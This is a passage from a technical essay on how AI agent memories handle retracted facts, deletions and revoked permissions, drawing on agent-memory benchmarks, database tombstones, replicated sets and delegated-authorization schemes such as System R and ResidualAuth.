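| TRACE | A checkpoint of the agent's work, with its sources | It checks old memories against later events when the agent returns | Recorded links and a model's judgement |
| MemoRepair | Links to everything derived from a source | It withdraws everything downstream, then readmits what it has repaired and checked | Its interface, which assumes they are complete |

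Tether has the most convincing results. In one of its test histories, a software library passes a check in the first session. In session 23 the user mentions that a signing key is no longer valid, without naming the library that depends on it, and in session 29 asks the agent to publish the library. With an ordinary memory that stores facts separately, GPT-6-luna published 62 per cent of the objects that had lost something they depended on. With Tether it published 0.3 per cent, while making 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

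Giving the model more to read did not work as well. When the models writing and reading the ordinary memory both saw the entire store, the agent still published 25 per cent of these objects. The store contained both the old result and the retraction, but the model often failed to connect them.

Tether works out which results still stand at each reading, and never writes the withdrawal into the old result. When Wang, Wu and colleagues stored the withdrawn status instead, unsafe publications rose to 2.0 per cent, because the writing model more often didn't mark the objects that had themselves failed. This supports keeping a system's deductions separate from what people told it.

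PACMI's results provide less evidence about tracing. PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, against 29 for the best competing method. Without the tracing step it made 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from a separate step that warns the answering model when a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, PACMI got 50 of the 100 questions of this kind wrong instead of 3. Each test case had only six old memories and the model received five entries at a time, so the new evidence was usually among them anyway.

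### One support or several

These systems make different assumptions about a conclusion with more than one support. Tether and PACMI treat every support as necessary. This is right for Tether's tests, where an object passes only if everything it depends on passes, but it would make the bookkeeper doubt a refund that a receipt still proves.

Stashbird keeps a fact as long as at least one source still supports it. If a user mentions the same fact in two conversations and deletes one, the fact stays until the other is deleted. Biringa and colleagues tested 263 deletions, and Stashbird removed every unsupported fact while keeping every supported one. Deleting only the conversation left all the unsupported facts in place, while deleting everything connected with it removed supported facts in 481 instances. In a separate test of repeated and corrected facts, Stashbird reached the right final state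 in all 20 sequences, compared with 8 when the researchers turned off the step that reconciles new facts with old ones.

But the bookkeeper needed both the email and the bank statement to conclude that the refund had arrived. If Stashbird listed both as sources, deleting the email would still leave the bank statement, so the conclusion would stay in memory. Chae and colleagues found this fault in another repair system, which keeps any conclusion that still has one untouched source. Doyle's justifications avoid both mistakes because they distinguish premises that are needed together from separate reasons for the same conclusion.

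### Finding the right replacement

An agent that notices a conclusion may be wrong still has to work out the right one. Xu and colleagues separated these two problems by simulating a year of one person's emails, meetings and tasks. HoldMem stored 48 values derived from these records. Some were simple, such as an employer's name. Others followed the person's own definitions, such as "important contacts", defined as people with whom they had at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

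When the person changed a definition, a version of HoldMem that never invalidated anything gave the right answer for 7.5 per cent of the affected values. A version that caught nearly every change and had Qwen3.5-9B recalculate the values got 6.7 per cent right. The small model could not do the calculation, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 could if it had the records. After changes to the records themselves, it re-derived 92 per cent of the affected values correctly when given every relevant record, but only 50 per cent when given a selection of about 6,000 tokens. A good model working from a summary could therefore fail because the summary omits records it needs.

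Deletion comes closest to a bare retraction, since the right answer is usually that the value is no longer known. Detecting deletions helped even the small model. Its accuracy on the affected values rose from 9 to 58 per cent when HoldMem re-derived everything from a source that had changed, and to 55 per cent when it relied on the model's citations. The citations were less reliable after other changes, missing 17 per cent of the affected values when records changed and 32 per cent when definitions did. Most of the misses came from new records, which did not yet exist when the model made its citations. For example, a meeting next week can make someone an important contact.

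Once a retraction is detected, MemoRepair first takes everything that followed from the retracted fact out of use, so the agent cannot act on a doubtful conclusion before it is repaired. A memory may return only after everything it depends on is valid again. MemoRepair can also choose which repairs are worth the work, but in Chae and colleagues' simulation its default settings selected every affected memory for repair, so this choice saved no work.

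TRACE relies least on links recorded in advance, and reconstructs dependencies only when they matter. When an agent returns, one model pass looks for later events that might undermine its old memories, and another checks each suspected pair. On a set of STALE benchmark cases in which a new event undermines an old memory without mentioning it, TRACE scored 52 per cent with a Qwen model, compared with 30 per cent for the best of the five simpler methods. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens. It gave no consistent advantage when updates stated outright what had changed.

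Finding hidden dependencies gets harder the longer the agent is away. In a smaller experiment, TRACE's score fell from 73 per cent after short absences to 43 per cent after long ones. A method that revises memory whenever something new arrives scored 81 per cent overall in the same experiment, compared with 59 per cent for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens.

### From separate records to summaries

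Most of these tests store each conclusion as its own record, but a summary may put the refund, the closed dispute and ten other findings into one paragraph. Chae and colleagues point out that a block of text needs the combined certificates of all its claims, so a change to any premise puts the whole block in doubt. Attaching sources to each claim would avoid this, but the next compaction would have to copy every source correctly, and none of these studies tests whether a model can do that.

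Stashbird keeps both records and summaries. Deleting a conversation updates the separate facts but leaves the running summary and the saved checkpoint unchanged. Stashbird uses the summary and checkpoint when it extracts facts from later conversations, so a deleted fact could return from the summary. MemoRepair treats summaries as derived memories to withdraw, but it needs information about which sources each summary drew on.

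The tests also make dependencies unusually easy to find. In Chae and colleagues' simulation, the model that recorded the links could read the rule behind each conclusion, such as "at least two of four". The bookkeeper has no rule stating that the refund depends on an account number, so the 95 to 100 per cent result is a poor guide to how well an agent would do with ordinary summaries.

Tether's model had to find the links in ordinary messages, and it did so almost perfectly when a message stated the dependency in the same session as the agent's check. When the dependency came up in an earlier session, the model recorded 84 per cent of the links and the agent published 9.4 per cent of the objects it should have held back. When it came up later, the model recorded 66 per cent and the agent published 22.1 per cent. Compaction could easily separate a dependency from the step that relies on it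 in the same way. If it removes Monday's email before the agent reads the bank statement, the model that records the refund may no longer have any information about where the account number came from.

Even perfect links don't help if the agent fails to record the withdrawal. Wang, Wu and colleagues replayed real security warnings about software written in Go. When the user forwarded a warning and asked for a new check, Tether stopped every publication that depended on the faulty software. But when the user only mentioned the warning in passing, the writing model left most of the faulty versions marked as safe, and the agent published about two thirds of them, with or without Tether.

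## Deletion markers in distributed databases

A withdrawn fact can return even after the withdrawal is recorded, if an old copy survives somewhere the withdrawal never reached. Engineers who run distributed databases have dealt with this problem since the 1980s. These databases keep copies of the same data (replicas) on several servers, so that they still work when one server fails. The servers regularly compare their copies and pass on whatever the others have missed.

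### How a deletion comes undone

Suppose three servers hold a supplier's account number, and somebody deletes it while the third server is offline. The last two columns show what servers 1, 2 and 3 hold, in that order.

| Day | Event | Without tombstones | With tombstones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | All three servers store the number | number, number, number | number, number, number |
| Wednesday | Servers 1 and 2 carry out the deletion while server 3 is offline | empty, empty, number | tombstone, tombstone, number |
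| Thursday | Server 3 comes back and the servers synchronise | number, number, number | tombstone, tombstone, tombstone |

Without tombstones, servers 1 and 2 look the same on Thursday as if they had missed Monday's message. Synchronising then copies the item back to them, which undoes the deletion. *Tombstones*, from the documentation of the widely used open-source database Apache Cassandra, describes the same case and calls an item that returns this way a "zombie".

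A tombstone records a deletion as data with its own timestamp, and servers copy it to one another like any other data. Queries ignore every value older than the tombstone. A newer value overrides the tombstone, so someone can enter the deleted data again later.

Deletion markers go back at least to *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989), a Xerox report by Alan Demers and colleagues that first appeared in 1987. Xerox had a network of several hundred servers, and its engineers found that deleting an item from one server made the others send it back. They replaced deleted items with "death certificates", which spread through the network and removed any older copy they reached.

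This works only if each copy keeps its original date. Server 3's copy reaches the others on Thursday, but it still has Monday's date, so Wednesday's tombstone overrides it. If the servers dated the copy by its arrival, it would override the tombstone and restore the number.

### When a database may discard a tombstone

Tombstones would eventually fill the disks if nobody removed them. The simplest rule is to keep each one for a fixed time. Xerox's servers kept them for 30 days, and Cassandra's default is ten days (864,000 seconds).

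Cassandra's developers chose to keep tombstones for a fixed period because they saw no simple way to know when one was safe to remove. "In a fully distributed system, we can't," they wrote on Apache Cassandra's wiki. They could have added a separate program to coordinate the servers, but people would then have had to maintain two systems.

Keeping tombstones for a fixed period fails if a server stays offline for longer than that. By the time it returns, the others have discarded their tombstones, and the old number spreads again. Once the tombstones are gone, the old copy must be discarded too, so Cassandra's developers advise treating such a server as failed and replacing it.

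ScyllaDB's *Preventing Data Resurrection with Repair Based Tombstone Garbage Collection* (2022) shows that a much shorter absence can have the same result. In ScyllaDB, a database that works like Cassandra, a deletion can succeed when two of three servers confirm it. The two servers hold the message for the third, but only for a limited time. If the third server returns after that time but within the ten days, it has the old value and no tombstone, and only a repair, which compares all the replicas, will fix this. If no repair runs before the ten days are up, the other two servers discard their tombstones, and a later query may return the deleted value. Repairs have the lowest priority, and operators sometimes put them off in busy periods such as the holiday shopping season.

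Apache Cassandra recommends repairing every server at least once every seven days, which leaves three days before a tombstone expires. That margin can be too small if repairs are slow. Suppose a four-day repair checks a record on its first day, just before someone deletes that record. The next repair starts on day seven and may not reach the record until day eleven, a day after the tombstone has expired.

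ScyllaDB's solution was to base tombstone removal on repair instead of elapsed time. In its repair mode, a server may discard a tombstone only after a repair has copied it to every replica, so the tombstone stays longer if the repair is late and can be removed sooner if it is early. The mode was experimental in 2022, but by version 6.2 an answer in *How the tombstones work in Scylla*, on the company's forum, treated it as the setting users should expect to see.

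Xerox's engineers had also considered keeping each death certificate until they had proof that every server had received it. But a server that failed permanently could block the certificate's removal until someone formally removed that server from the network. With several hundred servers, at least one was often unreachable for hours or days.

"Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance" proposed a compromise called dormant death certificates. Once a certificate has had time to reach every server, old copies of the deleted item rarely turn up, so most servers can delete the certificate. A few servers, chosen at random, keep it for much longer. If one of them receives an old copy of the item, it reactivates the certificate and sends it to every server again.

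The gain is large. Let *n* be the number of servers and *r* the number that keep a dormant copy. Every server keeps the certificate for a time τ₁, and the *r* chosen servers keep it for a further τ₂. *Dormant Death Certificates*, the source text of that part of the Xerox report, compares this with a single fixed period τ that uses the same amount of storage:

τ₂ = (τ − τ₁) × *n* / *r*

With 300 servers and four dormant copies, cutting the general period from 30 days to 15 frees enough space to keep the dormant copies for 1,125 days, or about three years. The risk of losing all four copies is small, reaching one in 16 by the time half the servers have permanently failed. The scheme also breaks down if the network grows so large that certificates take longer than τ₁ to reach every server. Servers then reactivate old certificates increasingly often, and the extra traffic slows delivery further.

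Reactivating a dormant certificate must not change what it cancels. Suppose someone deletes a number on Wednesday and reinstates it on Friday, and a server reactivates the certificate a month later. If the server gave the certificate a new date, the certificate would also delete Friday's entry. Demers and colleagues therefore gave each certificate two dates. Servers use the original date to determine which copies to cancel, and the second only to determine how long to keep the certificate and pass it on.

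### Older versions on the same server

A tombstone may also be hiding an older version on its own server. Cassandra never edits a data file after writing it. It writes changes to new files, and a query uses the newest value it finds in any file. A background job merges old files into fewer, larger ones. Database engineers call this "compaction", but it follows fixed rules, and no model decides what to keep.

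Suppose Monday's file contains the account number, Wednesday's contains the tombstone and Thursday's contains neither. If the job merged only Wednesday's and Thursday's files and dropped the tombstone, Monday's number would become visible again. Cassandra therefore drops a tombstone only if its ten days are over and the merge includes every file that could hold older data for the same record. The merge can leave out files that hold only newer data.

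Another database, Aerospike, keeps an index in memory and rebuilds it from disk after some restarts. An ordinary deletion removes only the index entry, so rebuilding the index can bring the record back. According to Aerospike's *Durable deletes*, the safer kind of deletion writes a tombstone to disk. A program called the tomb raider later marks every tombstone for removal, scans the disk, and unmarks any tombstone whose record still has an older copy there. It removes the rest only if they have reached a minimum age (one day by default), the server is not waiting for data from other servers, and the deletion has been sent to any other data centres.

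The details differ, but in each case it is safe to discard a marker only when no older copy is left that could bring the item back.

### Sets that need no tombstones

Amazon's Dynamo database merged two simultaneous versions of a shopping cart by keeping every item that was in either, so an item the customer had removed could reappear. Some replicated sets solve this problem because they can distinguish a removed item from a new one without keeping a marker for each removal.

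An observed-remove set gives every addition its own tag, even when someone adds the same item twice. Removing an item removes only the tags the server has seen. In the basic version, the server keeps those tags as tombstones. *An Optimized Conflict-free Replicated Set* (Bieniusa, Zawirski and colleagues, 2012) replaced the tombstones with one counter for each server.

Each server numbers its own additions in order, and the other servers record the highest number they have received from it. Suppose the wrong account number was server 1's addition 5. Server 2 has received server 1's first eight additions and has since removed addition 5. When the two servers merge their sets, server 1 still has addition 5 and server 2 does not. Because 5 is no higher than 8, server 2 must have received the addition and removed it, so the merged set leaves it out. Addition 9 would be new to server 2, so the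 merged set would keep it. If someone enters the same account number again, that addition gets its own number, so the earlier removal does not affect it.

The storage needed depends on the number of current items and servers, not on how many items have been deleted. The method assumes that updates arrive in order, although a server can keep a list of exceptions. According to *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), modern designs of this kind generally avoid tombstones, but the extra data they keep instead usually grows with the number of replicas.

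If one server adds an item while another removes it, this design keeps the item. That suits a shopping cart, but removing the item would be safer for permissions, and a designer can choose that rule.

An agent could use the same method on its mailbox if its memory kept every fact that nobody had withdrawn. If that memory recorded that the agent had processed the first 212 emails, any fact from those emails that was missing from memory must have been removed. But a summary leaves out many facts for lack of space, so a missing fact may still be valid. The method would work better for a structured store that never drops an entry on its own, such as a complete list of permissions in force.

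Deletions are harder to handle in ordered lists than in sets. In a shared document, one person may delete a line while another inserts a new line after it. To put the new line in the right place, the software still needs to know where the deleted line was. In *Specification and Complexity of Collaborative Text Editing*, Attiya, Burckhardt and colleagues (2016) proved that for a large class of methods, with three or more replicas, the extra data needed to track deletions must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to the number of deletions.

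In the proof, Attiya and colleagues encode a string of *d* bits, where *d* is about half the number of deletions, in a series of edits that leaves only a very short visible document. They then show how to recover the whole string from what one replica has stored. Each of the 2^*d* possible strings therefore needs a different stored state, so at least one of those states must take up *d* bits. The result covers methods in which each replica sends out and applies changes as soon as it can, including every method for such lists that Attiya and colleagues knew of.

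Deletions can far outnumber the items that remain. Attiya and colleagues cite a 2009 count for the Wikipedia page on George W. Bush, which had about 500 lines but 1.6 million deletions, because changing a line counts as deleting it and inserting a new one.

The bound does not apply to sets, so it does not force an agent to keep a marker for every withdrawn fact or permission. It is more relevant to an agent's plan. If the manager deletes step 3 and a sub-agent then reports a new step to insert "after step 3", the main agent has to remember where step 3 was.

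### The copies an agent keeps

A bookkeeping agent may hold the account number in at least five places. Some agents also start sub-agents to do part of the work, and each sub-agent has its own context window and sometimes its own lasting memory.

| Copy | How the number could return | When this copy stops being a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The next summary repeats it from the last one | The current summary omits the number and the software cannot reload an older one |
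| Notes files | The agent opens a file that lists it | The agent has corrected every such file |
| Search index | The software rebuilds the index from old files | The index and the files behind it no longer contain the number |
| Old emails | The agent searches the mailbox for payment details | The email is gone, or has a label that the agent always sees with it |
| Sub-agents' memories | A sub-agent includes it in a report | Each sub-agent has confirmed the withdrawal, or its memory is gone |

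Under the discard rule, the agent may drop the marker for Wednesday's retraction only when the last column is true in all five rows. Monday's email will probably stay in the mailbox for years, since a firm has good reasons to keep its correspondence. The agent must therefore either keep the marker for as long as it can read the email or attach a label to the email. A label also protects any other agent that reads the email through the same software.

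A ten-day waiting period would be a poor substitute, because the agent might not look for the account number until the supplier's next invoice arrives a month later, after the marker has expired. Database servers synchronise regularly, so engineers can expect an old copy to have surfaced after a while, but an email can sit unread for a year and then be the first result in a search.

Thursday's compaction can break the rule about merging files because it covers the chat, which contains the retraction, but not the mailbox. If the summary leaves out the retraction, the result is the same as merging Wednesday's file without Monday's. The summarising model would need information about the email to determine that the retraction was still needed.

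Like a justification, a marker can be kept in a file outside the context window. It could stay there for years, and the software could retrieve it whenever the agent opens Monday's email or tries to store something from it. One copy is enough if the firm backs up the file and the software always checks it. If the check runs only when the model initiates it, the marker is no safer in the file than in the summary.

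Both the account number and the marker that withdraws it can end up with the wrong date. When the agent rereads Monday's email in a month's time, the software must still date the number from Monday, or the old number will look newer than the retraction. Suppose also that the manager writes on Friday that the number was right after all, and the following week's summary reads "as of today, the number is withdrawn". The refreshed date would make the old retraction override Friday's message. Each summary should keep the original date of a withdrawal and record its own date separately, as Xerox's engineers did with their two dates.

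If the manager supplies the correct number, that entry can replace the tombstone, because it is newer than the email and takes precedence over it. This works if the memory has a single field for the supplier's account number. If the memory is a collection of sentences, the agent may read the old email and conclude that the supplier has two accounts.

### Where the comparison fails

A database can match a tombstone to an old copy because both have the same key, such as "supplier 17, account number". An agent's copies have no such key. One note may give the number in full, another may mention "the account ending in 71" and a third "the usual account". A person or program has to judge whether each note refers to the withdrawn number. A model will sometimes miss a match and sometimes block a fact that only looks similar.

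An agent can also bring back a fact when no copy of it is left. Suppose it deletes the account number everywhere, including the mailbox. It later sees a payment on the bank statement for the amount of the disputed deposit, concludes that the payment came from the supplier, and stores the sender's account as the supplier's. This restores the deleted number, and for apparently sound reasons. The database rule is enough for database servers because they only copy what they receive, but an agent must also keep the marker while it has evidence from which it could work out the same wrong answer.

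When a deleted database record reappears, only that record comes back. An agent that starts believing the number again may also bring back the refund, much as under AGM's Recovery postulate, where adding back a removed belief restores the beliefs that were removed with it.

Finally, a database has a list of its replicas, so a repair can confirm that all of them have the tombstone, but nobody has a complete list of an agent's copies. A colleague may have forwarded the email or pasted the number into a spreadsheet that the agent will open next year. The agent can follow the discard rule only for the places it knows about, which is a reason to keep markers longer than the rule seems to require.

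### Erasing a fact without keeping it in the marker

The manager wants the bookkeeper to stop using a number and would not mind a marker that repeated it, but other people want their information deleted. If a customer asks the agent to forget that she is ill, a marker saying "do not remember that this customer is ill" still records her illness.

Summaries make erasure harder even without such a marker. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random secret strings in old chats, told the memory system to delete the strings, and then tried to extract them. They ran this test on 50 chat histories with two models, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o mini.

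When the software deleted only the original text, the summaries still revealed the secret in about 20 per cent of cases, about the same as with no deletion. With summaries of key facts, the rate stayed at 21 per cent after the deletion for Gemma and went from 20 to 22 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The summaries had already dropped most of the secrets because these were random strings, and deleting the original text did not remove the rest.

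Three other methods brought the rate down to zero: writing new summaries from the cleaned text, deleting every copy, and replacing the secret with "[REDACTED]" in every copy. But the secrets were easy to find because each copy contained the same unusual string. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that people usually ask an agent to delete meaningful facts, which a summary can reword, and that their test could not detect reworded facts. Writing new summaries seems the most promising method for such facts, because the software only has to find the fact in the original text and identify which summaries came from that text, however they are worded.

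*HEAMS*, a set of tests for agent memory, does use meaningful facts, and the results are much worse. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) told an agent a series of related facts over several sessions, then asked it to delete one and change another. They asked the agent the same questions before and after these requests. A deletion counted as a success only if the agent had known the fact before and no longer revealed it afterwards.

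| Memory system | Deletions that worked (%) | Changes that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MilaMem, a prototype built for the study | 47 | 3.05 |
| Letta | 19 | 3.66 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 2.44 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0 | 3.66 |
| Recent history kept word for word | 0 | 0.61 |

The zeros partly reflect how Goel and colleagues connected each system to the tests. Mem0 can delete a record by its identifier, but the connection did not offer that function. HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if it receives the exact text, so a deletion command can do little without a shared key. MilaMem can use a model to pick out the memories a request refers to, but it still failed more than half the time. The systems handled changes so badly at least partly because the agent also had to update facts that depended on the changed one and give only the new version.

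The scoring suits erasure better than retraction. If someone asks the bookkeeper agent about the account number, a good answer would be that Monday's number was wrong and that the agent is waiting for the right one. If the agent also quoted the wrong number as a warning, *HEAMS* would count that as a failed deletion.

A success in *HEAMS* also does not mean that the information is gone. MilaMem hides a deleted memory from searches but keeps it in a log of everything the system has received. mnem, a software library for agent memory, also keeps the forgotten item in storage, and searches skip it by default. Its tombstone contains the item's identifier, a date and a reason. The identifier reveals nothing, but the reason is free text, so an agent can disclose the forgotten information by writing something like "user no longer wants us to know about her illness".

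Database tombstones already avoid repeating the deleted value. An example in Apache Cassandra's documentation contains only the record's key and the time of deletion. This is safe as long as the key is not itself private, as a customer's email address would be. For an agent, there are several ways to name an item without restating it, and each recognises different copies:

| Marker | What it can recognise | What it gives away |
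|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the text | Nothing, so it cannot stop the fact from returning | That something was there |
| The identifier of the stored item | That item, but not the same fact under a new identifier | Nothing, unless the identifier or a note describes the fact |
| A pointer such as "the account number in Monday's email" | The number when the agent rereads that email, but not in a forwarded copy | What kind of fact it was and where it came from |
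| A hash of the exact text | The same text anywhere, but no paraphrase | Short or predictable text, which someone could guess |

A hash is a code that software computes from a text and cannot directly convert back. It protects account numbers only weakly because they are short. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this, provided the key stays out of the agent's memory.

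A marker could also name a whole category. *HEAMS* tested this with rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information", which a model applied to each new fact before MilaMem stored it. MilaMem could recall as many as all 96 forbidden facts without the filter, and at most 15 with it. But the filter also blocked many facts it should have let through, and recall of permitted facts fell from 100 to 84 per cent. For a customer who wants her illness forgotten, a rule like this reveals less than a marker that names the illness, and it can catch paraphrases that a hash would miss.

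Remembering a deletion conflicts least with erasing the deleted content when the agent can reach every copy. Once all the copies are gone and the fact can't be worked out from what remains, the discard rule allows the agent to delete the marker too. If one copy has to stay, such as an email the firm must keep, a marker pointing to it reveals little beyond what anyone with access to the mailbox could already find. Access to the marker should then be at least as restricted as access to the email, so the agent should not copy the marker into every summary and sub-agent.

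## What must be remembered about delegated permissions

A tombstone cancels one item, but revoking a permission can affect others whom the message doesn't mention. Suppose the firm's owner lets the manager send payment reminders and decide who else may send them, and the manager delegates the permission to the bookkeeping agent. If the owner later revokes the manager's permission, whether the agent keeps its own depends on who gave the permission to whom. A list of who may currently send reminders doesn't include that information.

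### Grants in a shared database

IBM researchers faced this problem in the 1970s while building System R, a multi-user database. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes its rules. A table's creator starts with every right to it, and nobody else has any. The creator can grant others a right, such as reading the table, and choose whether they can grant it further. *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, lecture slides from Purdue University (2005), describes the mechanism as essentially unchanged in the databases of that time.

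Without revocation, System R would need at most two rows for each user and table, one for the rights the user can pass on and one for the rest. Because users can revoke only grants they made, the system also has to record who made each grant, which takes more rows.

Revoking a grant in System R leaves the permissions as they would have been if the grant had never been made. Any later grants that depended on it disappear too, which is called cascading revocation. Reminders the agent has already sent remain authorised, as after any ordinary revocation.

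When a grant is revoked, System R lets a permission survive only if another chain of grants leads back to the owner. Holding the permission from somebody else is not enough, because grants can run in a circle. Suppose the manager had passed the permission to an assistant, who granted it back to the manager. After the owner's revocation, each would still hold it from the other, like two statements in a truth maintenance system that support only each other.

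To avoid tracing every chain, System R dates the grants and compares the dates. Here is how that works for the permission to send reminders:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday | The owner grants the permission to the manager |
| Tuesday | The manager grants it to the agent |
| Wednesday | The accountant, who has long had it from the owner, also grants it to the manager |
| Friday | The owner revokes Monday's grant |

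The manager keeps the permission because the accountant granted it on Wednesday. The agent loses it because the manager passed it on on Tuesday, when the manager held it only through Monday's grant. System R checks the date of the manager's oldest remaining permission, which is Wednesday, and revokes everything the manager granted before then.

Suppose the manager had repeated the grant on Thursday. System R keeps only the earlier date when the same person makes the same grant twice, so the agent still loses the permission on Friday. This is a mistake because Thursday's grant would have been valid even if Monday's had never existed. Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that the original mechanism could deny users a privilege they ought to have, and corrected it by storing repeated grants separately. The same mistake could occur in an agent's memory if its software merges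 duplicate entries, as Anthropic's consolidation does. Tuesday's and Thursday's messages look like duplicates, but on Friday only Thursday's still supports the permission.

The owner might want the agent to lose the permission regardless of what the accountant has done. Griffiths and Wade propose labelled grants for this case. If the owner labels Monday's grant and the manager passes the permission on under the same label, revoking that grant also removes the agent's permission, even though the manager still holds the permission from the accountant.

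### Kinds of revocation

People don't always want a revocation to cascade. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini (2017) say that an employee's earlier grants should stand if the employee moves to another job, but should be revoked if the employee has abused the permission. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a non-cascading revocation for cases like the job change.

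In 2001, Åsa Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices, which together give eight kinds:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the named person loses the permission | Global: people who received it from that person are affected too |
| Dominance | Weak: the named person keeps the same permission if others granted it | Strong: the revoker also overrides other grantors whose authority depends on the revoker |
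| Resilience | Delete: the grant disappears, and anyone entitled to may grant it again | Negative: a prohibition overrides old and new grants until someone lifts it |

The dominance choice depends on whether a person holds a permission independently of the revoker. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014), a person does so if an active chain of grants leads from the owner to that person without passing through the revoker.

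People rarely say which kind of revocation they mean. When a manager writes that the agent must no longer send reminders without being asked, the agent can't tell whether an assistant may permit it again next week. If a summary shortens the message to "reminder permission removed", the revocation reads like a deletion, and the agent would probably accept a new grant from the assistant. The original wording at least lets the agent see that it should ask.

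If a revocation deletes a grant, the grant stays deleted even when the revocation turns out to be a mistake. Suppose the manager grants the agent a permission and also lets the accountant overrule such grants, and the accountant deletes the agent's permission. The manager then decides that the accountant can't be trusted and takes that power away, but the agent's permission does not come back. If the accountant had issued a prohibition instead, it would have lost its force when the accountant lost that power, and the manager's original grant would apply again. Cramer and Casini therefore use prohibitions for every strong revocation.

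They also found that a memory can determine who has access without storing any dates. Some prohibitions allow later grants to override them, so the memory has to distinguish grants made before the prohibition from those made after it. An earlier version of their system did this by dating everything. The new version instead attaches a "shield" to each later grant, which marks it as safe from that particular prohibition.

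### Two histories with the same permissions

Two histories can give the same people access now and still lead to different results after the same further actions. Cramer and Casini mention this in passing, and *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a measure of what an agent must remember. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving an agent's lasting state than on governing it or giving it up, which left room for such work.

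The paper's example compares two worlds. In both, an organisation grants a permission to Agent 1, which passes it on to Agent 2, and Agent 2 schedules a data export. In World B, the organisation has also granted the permission to Agent 2 directly. Before the export runs, the organisation revokes Agent 1's permission. Agent 2 must cancel the export in World A, where its only permission came through Agent 1, but may go ahead in World B.

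Before the revocation, a summary of who may do what would say that both agents may export data, whichever world it described. Adding who can pass the permission to whom, directly or through others, would not distinguish the two worlds, because the organisation could already reach Agent 2 through Agent 1. The worlds differ only in the organisation's direct grant to Agent 2. That grant looks redundant before the revocation, so leaving it out of the summary would seem a safe way to save space.

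For the bookkeeper, "The agent may send reminders" is therefore too short. "The agent may send reminders, with permission from the manager, who has it from the owner" is enough to work out what happens when the manager leaves the firm. If the owner has also given the agent permission directly, the summary must include that too.

Choi and colleagues define what a memory must preserve by looking at possible futures. A future is any sequence of grants, revocations and uses of a permission. The residual authorization state of a history *h* is the set of all futures *z* that would be valid after it:

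ρ(*h*) = {*z* : every step of *h* followed by *z* is valid}

Two histories have the same residual state if the same futures are valid after each. An error-free memory must distinguish any two histories with different residual states, but it can discard everything else. For example, if the manager let an intern send reminders and later revoked the permission, the memory can drop both messages, provided nothing else depended on them.

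### How much a list of permissions hides

The three theorems in *ResidualAuth* concern a simplified organisation with one owner and *N* other people or agents. All messages are genuine. Anyone who has a permission may pass it on, and a person or agent has it exactly when an unbroken chain of grants leads to them from the owner. Repeating a grant or revoking one that doesn't exist changes nothing. Separate permissions don't affect one another.

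The theorems cover two ways of treating grants made by someone who has since lost the permission. Cascading revocation deletes those grants, while the other rule keeps them inactive unless the person regains the permission. Unlike System R, neither rule compares the dates of grants, so in Friday's example the agent would keep its permission.

By Theorem 1, for any *N* ≥ 2, histories with the same access and the same routes for passing it on can have at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) different residual states.

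In the proof, everyone is in a line behind the owner, and each person grants the permission to the next, so everyone has access. Anyone may also grant it directly to someone further down the line. With ten people behind the owner, there are 55 possible grants down the line. Ten of them form the chain, and the other 45 are optional and don't affect who has access or who can reach whom.

Each optional grant affects who can use the permission after certain revocations. For example, if everyone ahead of the seventh person except the third revokes any direct grant to the seventh, the seventh can use the permission only if the third granted it. The memory must therefore hold 45 independent yes-or-no answers, or 45 bits. These bits distinguish about 35 trillion histories that look identical in a list of current permissions. Each additional permission requires another 45 bits.

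**Theorem 2** gives the total memory needed, up to a constant factor. With *r* permissions it grows like *rN* if nobody can revoke anything and like *rN*² if they can. Suppose instead that grants cascade and each person may hold a permission from at most Δ others at once. The memory then grows like *rN*Δ log₂(*eN*/Δ), where *e* is about 2.718. The exact formulas in the paper give these figures for ten people and one permission:

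| Rule | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| No revocation | about 10 |
| Revocation, with any number of grants to each person | about 100 |
| Cascading revocation, with one grant to each person | about 32 |

Allowing only one grant to each person saves two thirds of the memory, but then nobody can have a second source of permission. If the manager leaves, the agent loses its permission even though the owner would have granted it directly.

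**Theorem 3** covers memories that are allowed to make mistakes. Suppose that each of the *m* optional grants exists with probability one half, independently of the others, and that the memory retains at most *b* bits of information about them. Someone then picks one of the grants at random and asks whether it exists, in the way described above. If the answer relies only on the memory, the probability of error ε is at least the value between 0 and ½ that solves

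−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) = 1 − *b*/*m*

With *m* = 45 and *b* = 20, the right-hand side is 0.556, so answers from the memory will be wrong at least 12.9 per cent of the time, even with the best possible encoding. Storing 20 of the answers and guessing the other 25 would be wrong 28 per cent of the time. A list of current permissions contains none of the 45 bits, so an agent that relies on it would do no better than chance.

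An agent can lower this limit by rereading the history or checking a ledger, but not by thinking for longer, because that adds no information about the grants.

The percentages don't carry over directly to real summaries. A token can hold many bits, so 20 bits doesn't translate into a summary length. Real grants also follow patterns that a short note can capture, such as every manager authorising their own team. Few organisations will revoke all but one of the grants to one person to find out whether the last one exists. The two-world example is much more ordinary, since it needs only one person to leave.

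### Space, upkeep and use

For ten people and one permission, the theoretical minimum is a hundred bits, or about 13 bytes. A ledger that a model can read is larger but still small. *ResidualAuth* tests whether models can keep such a ledger up to date and answer correctly from it.

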